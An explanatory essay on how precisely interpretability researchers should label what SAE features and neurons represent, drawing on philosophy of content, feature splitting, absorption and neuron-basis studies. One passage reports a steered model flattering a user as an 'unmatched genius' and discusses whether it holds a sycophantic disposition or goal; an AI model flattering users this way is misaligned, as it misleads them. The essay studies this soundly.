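# How precisely should the content of a learned feature be stated?

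## What does it mean to say what a feature represents, and how can one answer be finer than another?

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that explains what neural networks do by examining their internal workings. Many of its findings are claims about what a part of a network represents. For example, one part of a language model represents the Golden Gate Bridge, and another represents errors in computer code. Such a claim is a content attribution, and the few words a researcher uses to state it are its label.

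What a feature represents can be stated more or less precisely. Suppose part of a model becomes active whenever a text is about water. One researcher might label it "liquid", another "water", another "clear drinkable liquid", and a chemist "H2O". These labels differ in meaning, but each fits much of what the researchers observed. Philosophers have debated similar choices about words, thoughts and perceptions since the late nineteenth century. They speak of the grain of content, which is finer when a description distinguishes between more contents. Interpretability research has no settled convention about grain, partly because "finer" has several meanings, each requiring different evidence.

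### Features, directions and neurons

A neural network processes its input through a series of layers. Each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, from the numbers it receives. A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes new activations for every token. A list of n activations defines a point in n-dimensional space. Each neuron corresponds to one entry in the list, and so to one axis of the space. A direction is more general because it can combine many entries in fixed proportions, so activity along a direction can rise sharply while each neuron changes only a little.

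Early interpretability researchers examined neurons one at a time and often could not make sense of them. *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), a study by the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. One explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of neuron activations. The directions are nearly at right angles to one another, and a space of many dimensions has room for far more such directions than it has axes. A single neuron would then contribute to many directions and respond to unrelated inputs, even though each direction has a clear meaning.

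The usual tool for finding the directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network that researchers train on the activations of the model under study. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. Write x for the activations at one layer for one token. The SAE approximates x as a weighted sum of directions from a fixed dictionary:

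x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + f₃(x)d₃ + …

Here d₁, d₂, … are the directions, b is a constant, and the weight fᵢ(x) is the activation of feature i. The SAE computes each weight as fᵢ(x) = max(0, eᵢ·x + cᵢ), so a feature's activation is either zero or positive. Training sets the list of numbers eᵢ and the number cᵢ, along with the directions and b. It reduces both the squared error of the approximation and the sum of the weights, each multiplied by the length of its direction. The penalty on the weights drives most of them to zero, so any one token uses only a few of the dictionary's many features. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstruction was partial, accounting for at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. In the largest dictionary, about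 65% of the features never became active in a sample of ten million tokens.

After this procedure, a researcher or a language model labels a feature by reading the passages on which it is most active and writing down what they have in common. For the best-known feature in the 34-million-feature dictionary, nearly all of those passages mention the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues checked this label in two ways. First, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade roughly a thousand of the feature's activations on a scale from 0 (the label is irrelevant to the text) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies it). Strong activations scored high, while weaker ones also occurred on text about other tourist attractions and similar bridges. Second, they held the feature at ten times its highest observed value while the model under study answered a question, and it described itself as the Golden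 Gate Bridge.

How much such checks establish is open to dispute. A label with a good score predicts which new passages will activate the feature. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort interpretability evidence by the kind of question it can answer. They regard this predictive success as an association between a description and an activation, which does not show that the feature corresponds to the concept the label names. Interventions provide more evidence, but they argue that even interventions cannot determine a feature's meaning precisely.

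Neurons have also re-emerged as an alternative to dictionary directions. In 2024 Templeton and colleagues found little overlap between their features and single neurons: for 82% of the features they sampled, the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. They also found randomly chosen neurons much harder to interpret than randomly chosen features. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the neurons in a model's MLP layers (the blocks that contain its neurons) are as sparse a set of units as SAE features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) identifies a class of features that each track a single neuron in transcoders, relatives of the SAE that imitate what an MLP layer computes. The remaining transcoder features vary from one training run to the next, but they include many additional interpretable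 concepts. In an October 2026 essay, quoted and assessed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *I Can See Everything*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activity, taken separately) in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026), Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind worries that researchers can make sense of some of what a neuron does without any guarantee that the picture is complete.

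The question of how precisely to state a feature's content depends little on whether the right unit turns out to be a neuron or a dictionary direction, because somebody has to state what the unit represents in either case.

### Vehicle and content

The word "feature" has caused confusion because researchers use it for two different things. In *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024), the philosopher Iwan Williams collected examples from two of the field's most influential papers. Chris Olah and colleagues (2020) used the word for parts of the network when they wrote that weights connect features to one another, and for parts of a dog when they described neurons devoted to recognising "dog related features". Nelson Elhage and colleagues (2022) mostly used it for properties such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but sometimes for the directions in activation space that respond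 to such properties.

Williams's remedy is a distinction from the philosophy of cognitive science between the vehicle of a representation and its content. The vehicle is the internal thing that does the representing, such as the activity of a neuron or a direction. The content is the object, property, category or relation that the vehicle represents. The lines on a map, for example, are a vehicle, and the territory is their content. We can then ask whether a vision model represents dogs or just fluffy-looking things separately from where and how the network encodes them. The argument about neurons and directions is about vehicles, while the one about "water" and "H2O" is about content and would remain even if everyone agreed on the vehicle. The word "feature" is best kept for the vehicle. Joshi and colleagues do this strictly, defining a feature as a subspace of a model's representation space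 and treating whether the subspace means anything as an empirical question.

What a vehicle needs in order to have content depends on the sense of "represent". In *Use and usability*, a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) distinguish three levels. At the least demanding level, a state represents whatever it carries information about, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. At the next level, the information must be useful for the system's goals or stored in a form the system could use. At the most demanding level, the system must actually use it. Much of the work in machine learning requires only the first level. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) see nothing wrong with that as engineering vocabulary, but they point out that philosophers usually also require the state to play the right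 kind of role in the system.

One reason to ask for more than information is that representations can be wrong. Baker and colleagues describe a person who puts on prism glasses that flip the visual image and then reaches to the left for an object on the right. The person's visual states misrepresent where the object is, but they carry just as much information about it as before, so information alone gives no ground for calling them mistaken. Similarly, a feature's activity on a glass of gin is an error if the feature represents water, but correct if it represents clear drinkable liquid. A label therefore both summarises when a feature is active and implies which of its activations are correct.

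Some features may have no content about the world at all. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) raises this possibility for a sycophancy feature from the SAE dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues. A system, like some people, can flatter without having the concept of flattery. So the feature might mark a disposition to flatter, and the label "sycophancy" would then describe the model rather than anything the model represents. Chalmers also allows that the model may have an explicit goal of being sycophantic, and he finds the results unclear.

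Chalmers describes the feature as active when the model is being sycophantic, but the published results show that it also responds to flattery in text the model reads. Templeton and colleagues found their "sycophantic praise" feature most active on passages in which one character flatters another, including a toast to the Emperor Nero. The feature also produces flattery. When the team held it at five times its maximum activation, the model called a user an unmatched genius for claiming to have invented the phrase "Stop and smell the roses". These results fit a representation of flattery that the model uses when it writes, but they don't rule out a mere disposition to flatter. Training to predict text rewards a model for continuing a flattering dialogue in the same tone, so flattering input could trigger a tendency to flatter without any concept of flattery in between. Testing whether the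 feature also helps the model do other things with flattery, such as criticise it or notice that it is insincere, would help to decide between the two readings.

Chalmers also suggests that a feature active on unsafe code might represent a whole proposition, that this code is unsafe, and that another feature might encode an attitude such as uncertainty. Questions about how fine-grained a feature's content is are easiest to state when the candidate content is an object, a property or a kind of stuff, and water is a convenient example.

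### Sense and reference

Two expressions can stand for the same thing and still differ in content. The German logician Gottlob Frege gave the classic account of how this is possible in an 1892 paper. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are old names for the evening star and the morning star, which are both the planet Venus. "Hesperus is Hesperus" is trivial, but astronomers had to discover that Hesperus is Phosphorus. If a name contributed only its object to a sentence, "Hesperus is Hesperus" and "Hesperus is Phosphorus" would have the same content, and neither could teach anyone anything. Frege concluded that a name has both a reference, which is the object it names, and a sense, which is the "mode of presentation" of that object. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that Frege took senses to be public, meaning that anyone who knows the language well enough can grasp them.

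Names with the same reference are interchangeable for most purposes, but not in reports of what somebody thinks. Hesperus and Phosphorus are both Venus, so if the Sun illuminates Hesperus, it illuminates Phosphorus. But an ancient astronomer could believe that Hesperus appears in the evening without believing that Phosphorus does. Frege explained this by proposing that a word inside such a report refers to its usual sense, so swapping the names changes what the report is about.

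A content attribution such as "this feature represents water" can be read in two ways. It might work like "this photograph shows water", which stays true when "H2O" replaces "water", because whatever shows water shows H2O. On this reading, the feature has referential content, which consists only of the objects and properties represented. Philosophers also call this content Russellian, after Bertrand Russell. The attribution might instead work like "Anna believes that there is water in the glass", which the same replacement can make false if Anna knows no chemistry. On this reading, the feature has Fregean content, which consists of modes of presentation. Philosophers of perception disagree about which kind of content perceptual states have.

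Frege's theory needs adjustment before it applies to neural networks, because it is about words and the people who understand them. No speaker understands a feature in the way that Anna understands "water". To attribute a mode of presentation to a feature, we need a substitute for understanding, and the obvious candidate is what the rest of the network does when the feature is active.

### Three differences of grain

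Suppose a language model is trained only on texts about one kitchen. The liquids in these texts are water, milk, coffee and olive oil, and all the water is clean tap water. One of the model's features is active on passages about water. An input satisfies a label when it is about something the label is true of, whatever words it uses. For any label L, let E(L) be the set of inputs in the data that satisfy L, and let W(L) be the set of all possible cases that satisfy L, including cases unlike any in the data.

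That last stipulation matters for language models because their inputs are words, so a label such as "water" could also mean that the word "water" occurs. Real dictionaries contain features of both sorts. Templeton and colleagues list the five features that are most active on the token "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge". One responds to the bridge itself, one to the word "bridge" in several languages, one to words in phrases that involve "Golden Gate", one to the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and one to the names of landmarks such as Machu Picchu. The philosophical difficulty arises only for labels that describe what a text is about. If labels described wording instead, "uses the formula H2O" and "uses the word water" would pick out different inputs and would be no harder to tell apart than "water" and "milk".

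With this in place, the four candidate labels differ as follows.

| Difference | Labels | Inputs in the data | All possible cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generality | "water" and "liquid" | E(water) lies strictly inside E(liquid) | W(water) ≠ W(liquid) |
| Choice of property | "water" and "clear drinkable liquid" | E(water) = E(clear drinkable liquid) | W(water) ≠ W(clear drinkable liquid) |
| Mode of presentation | "water" and "H2O" | E(water) = E(H2O) | W(water) = W(H2O), but each label presents the stuff differently |

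Labels can differ in generality, as a species differs from its genus. Every passage about water is about a liquid, but so are passages about milk, coffee and oil. "Water" is the finer label in the sense that it covers fewer passages.

"Water" and "clear drinkable liquid" cover exactly the same passages in this kitchen, which makes the labels coextensive in the data. They are still different properties, because muddy river water is neither clear nor drinkable, and gin is clear and drinkable but only partly water. Neither label is more general than the other, and the finer attribution specifies which of the two properties the feature represents.

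"Water" and "H2O" apply to the same things even in imagined cases, according to the view most philosophers have held since the work of Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam in the 1970s. On this view, water is H2O, and a liquid with a different composition would not be water, however much it resembled water. The labels differ in how they present the substance. "H2O" gives its chemical composition, while someone who has never heard of hydrogen can use "water".

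The inputs in the data are some of the possible cases, so E(L) is the part of W(L) that lies in the data. Two labels with the same W therefore have the same E, so no pair of labels can belong in two rows of the table. The data can affect whether a pair belongs in the first or second row, but not whether it belongs in the last. Adding one passage about gin to the kitchen texts puts E(water) strictly inside E(clear drinkable liquid), which turns the choice between two properties into a difference in generality. If we also add a passage about muddy water, neither set contains the other. No addition to the data can separate "water" from "H2O", because the two labels have the same W.

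Many pairs of labels fit none of the rows. For example, "water" and "milk" have no passages in common, so a dispute between them is about the facts, not grain.

The definition of a difference in presentation assumes that labels true of exactly the same possible cases stand for the same property. Some philosophers reject this assumption. A closed figure with straight sides has three sides exactly when it has three angles, yet having three sides and having three angles look like two properties. Anyone who thinks they are two will want another row in the table, for distinct properties that apply to exactly the same possible cases. The water example avoids this problem because few people would say that being water and being H2O are two properties.

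A label's generality is also independent of how its subject is presented. "Liquid" is a general label, but liquids can be presented, for instance, as matter that keeps its volume while changing its shape or as the state between solid and gas. So a researcher who calls a label "fine-grained" may mean only that it is specific, while a philosopher often means that it fixes a mode of presentation. Evidence that a feature is specific does not support the philosopher's claim.

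### What could settle each difference

Joshi and colleagues say that hypotheses form an equivalence class if a given set of interactions with a model does not distinguish them. They give the example of two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but behave differently near a magnet. Choosing between a coarser and a finer label for a feature likewise requires a test that can distinguish those two labels.

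The data are enough to determine how general a label should be. To choose between "water" and "liquid", we can test the feature on passages about other liquids, such as milk, coffee and oil. If it is active on them, "liquid" is the better label, and if it is inactive, "water" is. This test is essential because every passage that activates a water feature is about a liquid, so "liquid" will seem to fit perfectly to someone who inspects only those passages. Templeton and colleagues could measure how well active passages match a label, but they acknowledge having more difficulty measuring how reliably a feature responds to passages that ought to match.

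Labels for real features are harder to compare because a feature can be strongly or weakly active. Templeton and colleagues describe a feature for transit infrastructure that is strongly active on trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and wormholes, and weakly active on instructions about which through-holes to use for a mechanical part. Whether the right label is "transit infrastructure" or something like "ways through" can depend on how weak activity must be to count as noise. The answer also holds only for a feature in a particular dictionary, because a larger dictionary may contain several more specific features in place of one general one. Researchers call this feature splitting.

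When two properties always occur together in the data, no statistic computed from those data can favour one over the other, so a researcher has to find or make new cases on which the candidate labels disagree. Templeton and colleagues did this for a feature they eventually labelled as representing code errors. They first saw it respond to a misspelt variable, "rihgt", in a short Python program. At that point "typing errors", "typing errors in Python" and "mistakes in code" all fitted. The same misspelling in C and Scheme programs also activated the feature, which counted against a label restricted to Python. The misspelling in an English sentence about walking directions did not activate it, which ruled out typing errors in general. Division by zero and invalid input to a function also activated it, although neither involves a spelling mistake.

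Cammarata's essay similarly revises the description of a neuron in an image model. Researchers had often cited this neuron as a hopeless mixture because it responded to the faces of foxes and the fronts of cars. According to the Hindustan Times report, Cammarata proposed that the neuron responds to pointy objects. It is also active for cats' faces and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Both descriptions cover fox faces and car fronts, but only "pointy objects" also covers pool tables.

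New cases can separate two properties without settling which one a feature represents. Suppose the kitchen model's feature becomes active on a passage about gin. It may represent clear drinkable liquids and be working correctly, or it may represent water and have made a mistake. Landau and Keren discuss the same ambiguity for a brain state that is usually caused by dogs but is also caused by a horse in poor light. The state could represent dogs, or it could represent dogs and badly lit horses. Deciding between such answers requires a theory of content, an account of what makes a state represent one thing and not another. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, list this among the places where interpretability researchers could borrow from philosophy.

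Putnam's Twin Earth is a famous case in which looking inside a system does not settle what it represents. The planet's rivers and taps run with XYZ, a liquid that resembles water in every obvious way but is not water, because its chemical composition is different. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, adapts the story to thinkers that have language but no senses. Of two physically identical thinkers, the one on Earth uses the word "water" to refer to H2O, and its twin uses it to refer to XYZ. Chalmers sees no obvious reason why language models should be different, if they refer to anything. If that is right, the same network could have features with different contents on the two planets, and no measurement of its activations would reveal the difference. A researcher would have to know where the training text came from. When such facts are missing, Chalmers suggests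 falling back on a description such as "the clear liquid around here", which fits both twins and in his view loses little explanatory power. This coarser description leaves the chemistry open for the practical reason that the researcher has no way to determine it.

Neither of these methods can detect a difference in mode of presentation. Every possible case that satisfies "water" also satisfies "H2O", so no input can make one label right and the other wrong. The statistical notion of information can't distinguish them either. Water and H2O are never present separately, so a state that carries information about the presence of one carries exactly the same information about the presence of the other. On the least demanding of the levels that Baker and colleagues describe, representing something is only carrying information about it, so there is no fact about whether a feature represents water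 or H2O.

The remaining difference is in how the system processes what it represents. Suppose that a model has two features, each active when a text is about water, whatever words the text uses. When researchers amplify one, the model writes about thirst, rain and washing up. When they amplify the other, it writes about hydrogen, bonds and molecular weight. Or suppose that the model has read that a flask contains H2O but doesn't mention the flask when asked what there is to drink, although it answers correctly after being told that the flask contains water. Such behaviour is the closest analogue in a network to Frege's astronomer, who accepts one sentence about Venus and doubts another. Researchers must test for the difference downstream of the feature, in what the network does with it, because everything upstream has been held equal.

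The evidence from actual models is suggestive but mixed. Chalmers, reviewing attempts to edit the facts stored in a language model, notes that the model handles "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately, although the words mean the same thing. By contrast, when Templeton and colleagues gave a model the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages, including Chinese, Russian and Greek, the same feature had the highest average activation every time. That feature also responds to pictures of the bridge. The first layers of any model will treat different words differently because they are different inputs, so early separation alone shows nothing about modes of presentation. The separation matters only if it lasts to the point where the model uses the information. The bridge's names in different languages have already converged on one feature by the middle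 layer.

Even a lasting separation between the two water features would not convince everyone that content includes modes of presentation. A Fregean would take the two features as evidence for two contents, but a Russellian could accept every measurement and reply that the model has two vehicles with the same content, just as two maps can show the same town.

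## How general is the content of a feature?

One dictionary for the kitchen model might have a single feature for liquids in general, while a larger dictionary trained on the same activations has four features for particular liquids instead.

### Why a larger dictionary splits a general feature

Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* gives an example of such feature splitting for base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. A small dictionary had one feature for base64 text. A larger one had three: one for letters in base64, one for digits, and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text.

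This happens because SAE training trades off the reconstruction error against the penalty on the weights. Suppose the kitchen model's activations on a passage about water, milk, coffee or oil are the sum of two perpendicular parts, each of length 1. One part is common to all four liquids and the other is specific to the liquid in the passage. If the dictionary has room for only one direction, the best choice lies close to the common part. That direction is a general feature, and most of what is specific to each liquid becomes reconstruction error.

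With room for five directions, the SAE could reconstruct everything exactly by using one direction for liquids in general and one for each specific part. Every passage would then need two active features, each with a weight of 1, for a total weight of 2. Four directions can also reconstruct everything exactly, with a smaller penalty. Each points halfway between the common part and one specific part, so a passage needs only one active feature, with a weight of √2, or about 1.41. This lowers the penalty by roughly 30%. The dictionary now has no feature for liquids in general, although the model's activations still contain the common part whenever a liquid comes up.

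Many recent SAEs have no penalty on the weights. A Top-K SAE, for example, computes a score for every feature, keeps the K highest on each token and sets the rest to zero. This similarly favors using one feature for a passage instead of two, because that frees one of the K places for another feature.

### Absorption

A dictionary may have room to split off only some of the cases. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, give an example from David Chanin and colleagues. One feature responds to tokens that start with the letter L, and another responds to the token "lion", so both should be active on "lion". But if the direction of the lion feature includes the starts-with-L part, the letter feature can stay at zero on that token, which lowers the penalty for the same reason as before. The letter feature remains active on "lamp" and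 "lemon". Researchers call this feature absorption. In terms of the arithmetic above, it is partial splitting.

If a feature's content is the range of inputs that activate it, the label must now be "starts with L, except lion". Under that label, the feature's inactivity on "lion" is correct, whereas under "starts with L" it is an error. But the exception may exist only in the number that the SAE computes, and not in the model. Later layers receive the model's activations, not the SAE's weights, and in the example the activations contain the same starts-with-L part on "lion" as on "lamp". A later layer that used this part to continue an alliteration would treat the two words alike.

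Evidence from a real model supports the same conclusion. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 36 dictionaries for the language model Gemma-2-2B on 168,964 tokens sorted by first letter. In one Top-K dictionary of about 4,000 features, the feature that best covered the letter S was inactive on 682 tokens that start with S. On 306 of these, a feature for the fragment "st" was active instead, and it also responded to "estanding", which does not start with S. Most of the absorbing features stood for words or stems, often together with their translations. Each accounted for about 1% of a letter feature's misses, and together they accounted for 50–71%. An accurate label for a letter feature's activity would therefore need dozens of exceptions.

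Zhang and colleagues also found that in Top-K dictionaries, the general feature usually scored above zero on the tokens it missed, but K other features scored higher. The frequency of these misses depended on how many features the SAE allowed to be active at once. In sparse dictionaries, the general feature was active in 41% of the cases where the specific one was. In denser dictionaries this rose to 91% and then to 99%, by which point the general feature was no longer specific to one concept. Because the misses depend on a training setting, they are poor evidence about what the model represents.

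### Neither complete nor atomic

If larger dictionaries only split features, a small dictionary would cover everything a larger one does, in less detail. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether any dictionary could provide a canonical set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

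To test completeness, they trained eight SAEs on the activations at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, doubling the number of features each time from 768 to 98,304. They then used a method they call SAE stitching, which moves features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. They first compared the features' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They called a feature in the larger dictionary a "reconstruction" feature if its similarity to some feature in the smaller dictionary exceeded 0.7, and "novel" otherwise.

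Adding novel features to the smaller dictionary tended to reduce its error, so these features carried information that the dictionary lacked. Adding reconstruction features tended to increase the error, because the dictionary then represented the same information twice. To transfer reconstruction features, Leask and colleagues had to remove the similar features from the smaller dictionary at the same time, and these swaps almost always lowered the number of active features.

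Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were novel relative to the smallest, and adding them cut the error by almost 10%. One was for the phrase "make sure", and its closest counterparts in the smallest dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3. The smaller dictionary's error rose from 2.7 on other inputs to 3.3 when this feature was active, while the larger dictionary's error rose only from 2.2 to 2.5. The same procedure worked on two dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, with a similarity threshold of 0.4.

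A small dictionary is therefore coarser than a large one and also leaves things out. In GPT-2 Small, the error fell each time the dictionary doubled in size, from 2.72 to 1.14, so even the second-largest dictionary was missing something. This makes it harder to infer from a dictionary how general a model's concepts are. If a dictionary has a feature for liquids but none for water, it may have merged water with the other liquids, or it may have failed to capture what is specific to water.

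Stitching also found features in larger dictionaries that resembled several features in a smaller one. Leask and colleagues explain them with an imaginary network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary of six features, one for each colour and shape, uses two active features to represent a blue square. A dictionary of nine features, one for each combination, uses only one. As with the four liquids, the larger dictionary uses one fewer active feature, but here it does so by joining two general features instead of dividing one. "Blue square" is more specific than either "blue" or "square", yet the larger dictionary contains no more information than the smaller one.

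To see whether real features are compounds of this kind, the researchers trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 feature directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE approximated each direction as a combination of about four of its own 2,304 features. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A feature for the Android operating system broke down into parts for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. Given only the descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size, and replacing them with the closest ordinary features did little harm to the meta-SAE.

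These results show that many directions are compounds, but it is less clear whether their contents are too. Max Planck was also a famous German scientist, so "Einstein" does not mean the combination of those parts. "Californian cities" is associated with Android, but no definition of Android would include it. The meta-SAE accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the remainder may include whatever distinguishes Einstein from Planck. A label that names Einstein can be correct even if the direction is a sum of directions for more general things.

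Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a unique, complete list of atomic features, and they advise researchers to choose a size that suits the task. They leave open the possibility that canonical units exist and that other methods could find them. They studied only two models, and all their dictionaries were much smaller than the largest one for Claude 3 Sonnet, which has 34 million features.

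### Changing only the random seed

Dictionaries of the same size can differ too. To test how much the random starting values of training matter, Paulo and Belrose trained two Top-K SAEs, each with 32,768 features, on the same layer of the language model Pythia 160M, with the same text in the same order. They then paired the features of one dictionary with those of the other to maximize the average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder (the numbers that detect the feature) and matching by decoder (the direction it adds to the reconstruction) gave the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

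Only 42% of the features were shared between the two runs. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model, 30% were shared in a dictionary of 131,000 features. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. These unshared features were less interpretable on average, but many had clear labels. A feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases appeared in one run but had no real counterpart in the second.

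The instability depends on the type of SAE. SAEs trained with a penalty on the weights agreed more often than Top-K SAEs. Leask and colleagues used such a penalty and found that 94% of features had a close match in another dictionary of the same size. Their dictionaries were also mostly smaller, and Paulo and Belrose found that agreement falls as dictionaries grow. Absorption does not seem to be the main cause, since longer training increases absorption but also makes the dictionaries agree more.

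Generality doesn't explain all of the disagreement, because the leftover features in two runs are usually about unrelated things. Still, a researcher who finds a narrow feature in one large Top-K dictionary can't be confident that a second run would produce one with the same boundary. Paulo and Belrose suggest thinking of features as useful ways of dividing activation space into categories, which can themselves be divided further.

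### Hierarchies in a lattice of concepts

If features come at many levels of generality, they might form a hierarchy, with water under liquids and liquids under substances. Zhang and colleagues developed a way to check this by treating a concept as the set of inputs it applies to, as E(L) does for a label L. A feature then defines the set of inputs on which it is active, and a group of features defines the set on which all of them are active. Ordering these sets by inclusion produces a concept lattice, a hierarchy in which an item can have several parents.

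In this framework, splitting means that several narrow features with little overlap together cover the inputs of one broad feature. Absorption means that a broad feature's set of inputs is missing some that belong to a narrower concept. In a faithful hierarchy, neither would happen, and a narrower concept's set would lie inside the broader concept's set.

Inclusion alone does not show a hierarchy of meaning. In one experiment, researchers trained SAEs on overlapping clusters of points in a plane. None of the clusters was a special case of another, yet a hierarchy appeared. The regions for inner clusters covered 92–95% of their neighbours further out, while those for outer clusters covered only 70–73% of their neighbours further in. This is partly because a simple SAE feature is active everywhere on one side of a straight boundary, so a region that includes an inner cluster easily includes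 whatever lies beyond it. As a result, when the researchers labelled the features chosen for a "parent" cluster by their best match, the label named the wrong cluster about 80% of the time, compared with less than 5% for "child" clusters.

Zhang and colleagues tested features in Gemma-2-2B against a hierarchy that certainly exists, since every token that starts with "st" also starts with "s". For each group of tokens with the same opening letters, they took the narrowest feature that was active on at least 70% of the group. Only 0.8% of 58,104 nested pairs of groups had properly nested features. In 39% of pairs, both groups led to the same feature, as with "w" and "wa", and in 29% neither feature contained the other. Tokens that start with "tw" ended up under W instead of T. The concept in the model seems to be something like "this letter near the start of the token", which is why the feature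 for B was also active on "getBean" and "listBox". Groups based on meaning failed in similar ways. For example, the features for weekdays mostly lay outside the feature for time.

The dictionaries did contain some sensible hierarchies. Using only the features, the researchers looked for the narrowest feature that contained most of another feature's tokens. When this broader feature was active on less than 1% of all tokens, the pair was a real category and member 70% of the time, as with Reuters and CNN under news media. But 87% of features sat under a much broader feature. If one feature contains most of another's tokens, that is a reason to check whether it is more general, but the label still needs its own evidence.

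### No single level, or a level that SAEs obscure

These findings have two possible interpretations. A model may have no single level of generality, so dictionaries of different sizes describe it equally well. Or it may compute at a particular level that SAE training obscures.

The way SAEs work undermines much of the apparent evidence for the first reading. A large enough SAE would replace "blue" and "square" with nine combinations even if the model always used colours and shapes separately. We should therefore expect larger dictionaries to contain narrower features, however general the model's own features are. The exceptions caused by absorption and the differences between seeds are equally weak evidence, because both depend heavily on how researchers set up the SAE.

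The second reading lacks positive support. No one has identified the supposed level by other means, and there is little reason to expect only one level. A model that answers questions about a kitchen can use both what water shares with milk (it spills) and what sets it apart (it puts out the fire under a pan, whereas oil feeds it). In the arithmetic above, the activations contain both parts, and later layers can use either. So "liquid" and "water" could both be correct labels, for different directions.

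Ordinary SAE training cannot show which directions matter in this way, because it measures only how well the dictionary reconstructs the activations. The behaviour of later layers would be more informative. If their response to a blue square is just the sum of their responses to blue and to square, the combination is a convenience of the dictionary. If their response differs from that sum, the combination is a unit for the model as well.

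### Do neurons supply a privileged level?

Neurons offer a check on this because they are parts of the network, and researchers don't choose how many to look for after training. They seemed of little use in 2023, when the median neuron in *Towards Monosemanticity* scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. Work from late 2026 makes them look much more useful, but it doesn't show that their level of generality is privileged.

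Cammarata estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata's 2023 project found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but it studied GPT-2 XL, a much older model, and Mowshowitz points out that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. For a closer comparison, Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons.

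*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), supports the general picture with experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations on each pass raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%, so its predictions depend mostly on the strong activations. Most neurons had a single role in the network's computations, or one that far outweighed the rest. Given a short description of a neuron, another model could distinguish passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy. That is a good result for interpretability but a mild test of generality, because random text seldom contains the closely related passages needed to tell whether a neuron responds to "water" or to "liquid".

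*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they contribute to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

Cammarata's own experiments give the clearest reason to doubt that neurons fix a privileged level. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, across a 300-fold range of sizes. In the small versions, one neuron covered many kinds of car, while the large versions had separate neurons for specific cars. This resembles feature splitting, but it happened in the network itself, without an SAE. It supports the first reading, at least to the extent that generality varies with a network's capacity. The neurons in a given network do have a definite breadth, unlike features whose breadth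 depends on dictionary size, but a larger network trained on the same pictures would have narrower neurons.

Even within one network, a neuron's breadth depends on how much of its activity counts. Cammarata describes a neuron for the Titanic that also activates weakly for other voyages and for steam engines, so its label is narrower if only strong activations count. Cammarata also acknowledges that the percentages depend on what one regards as "one thing", and Tigges and colleagues make the same point about whether a neuron counts as having one meaning. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still mix concepts.

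Such a disagreement is hard to settle by counting, as in the case of the neuron that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron does detect cats and cars, with a V shape as their common feature. Zhang and colleagues see no conflict between the two descriptions. In their lattice, the neuron defines one set of inputs, and whether that set counts as one concept or two depends on which concepts the researcher has names for.

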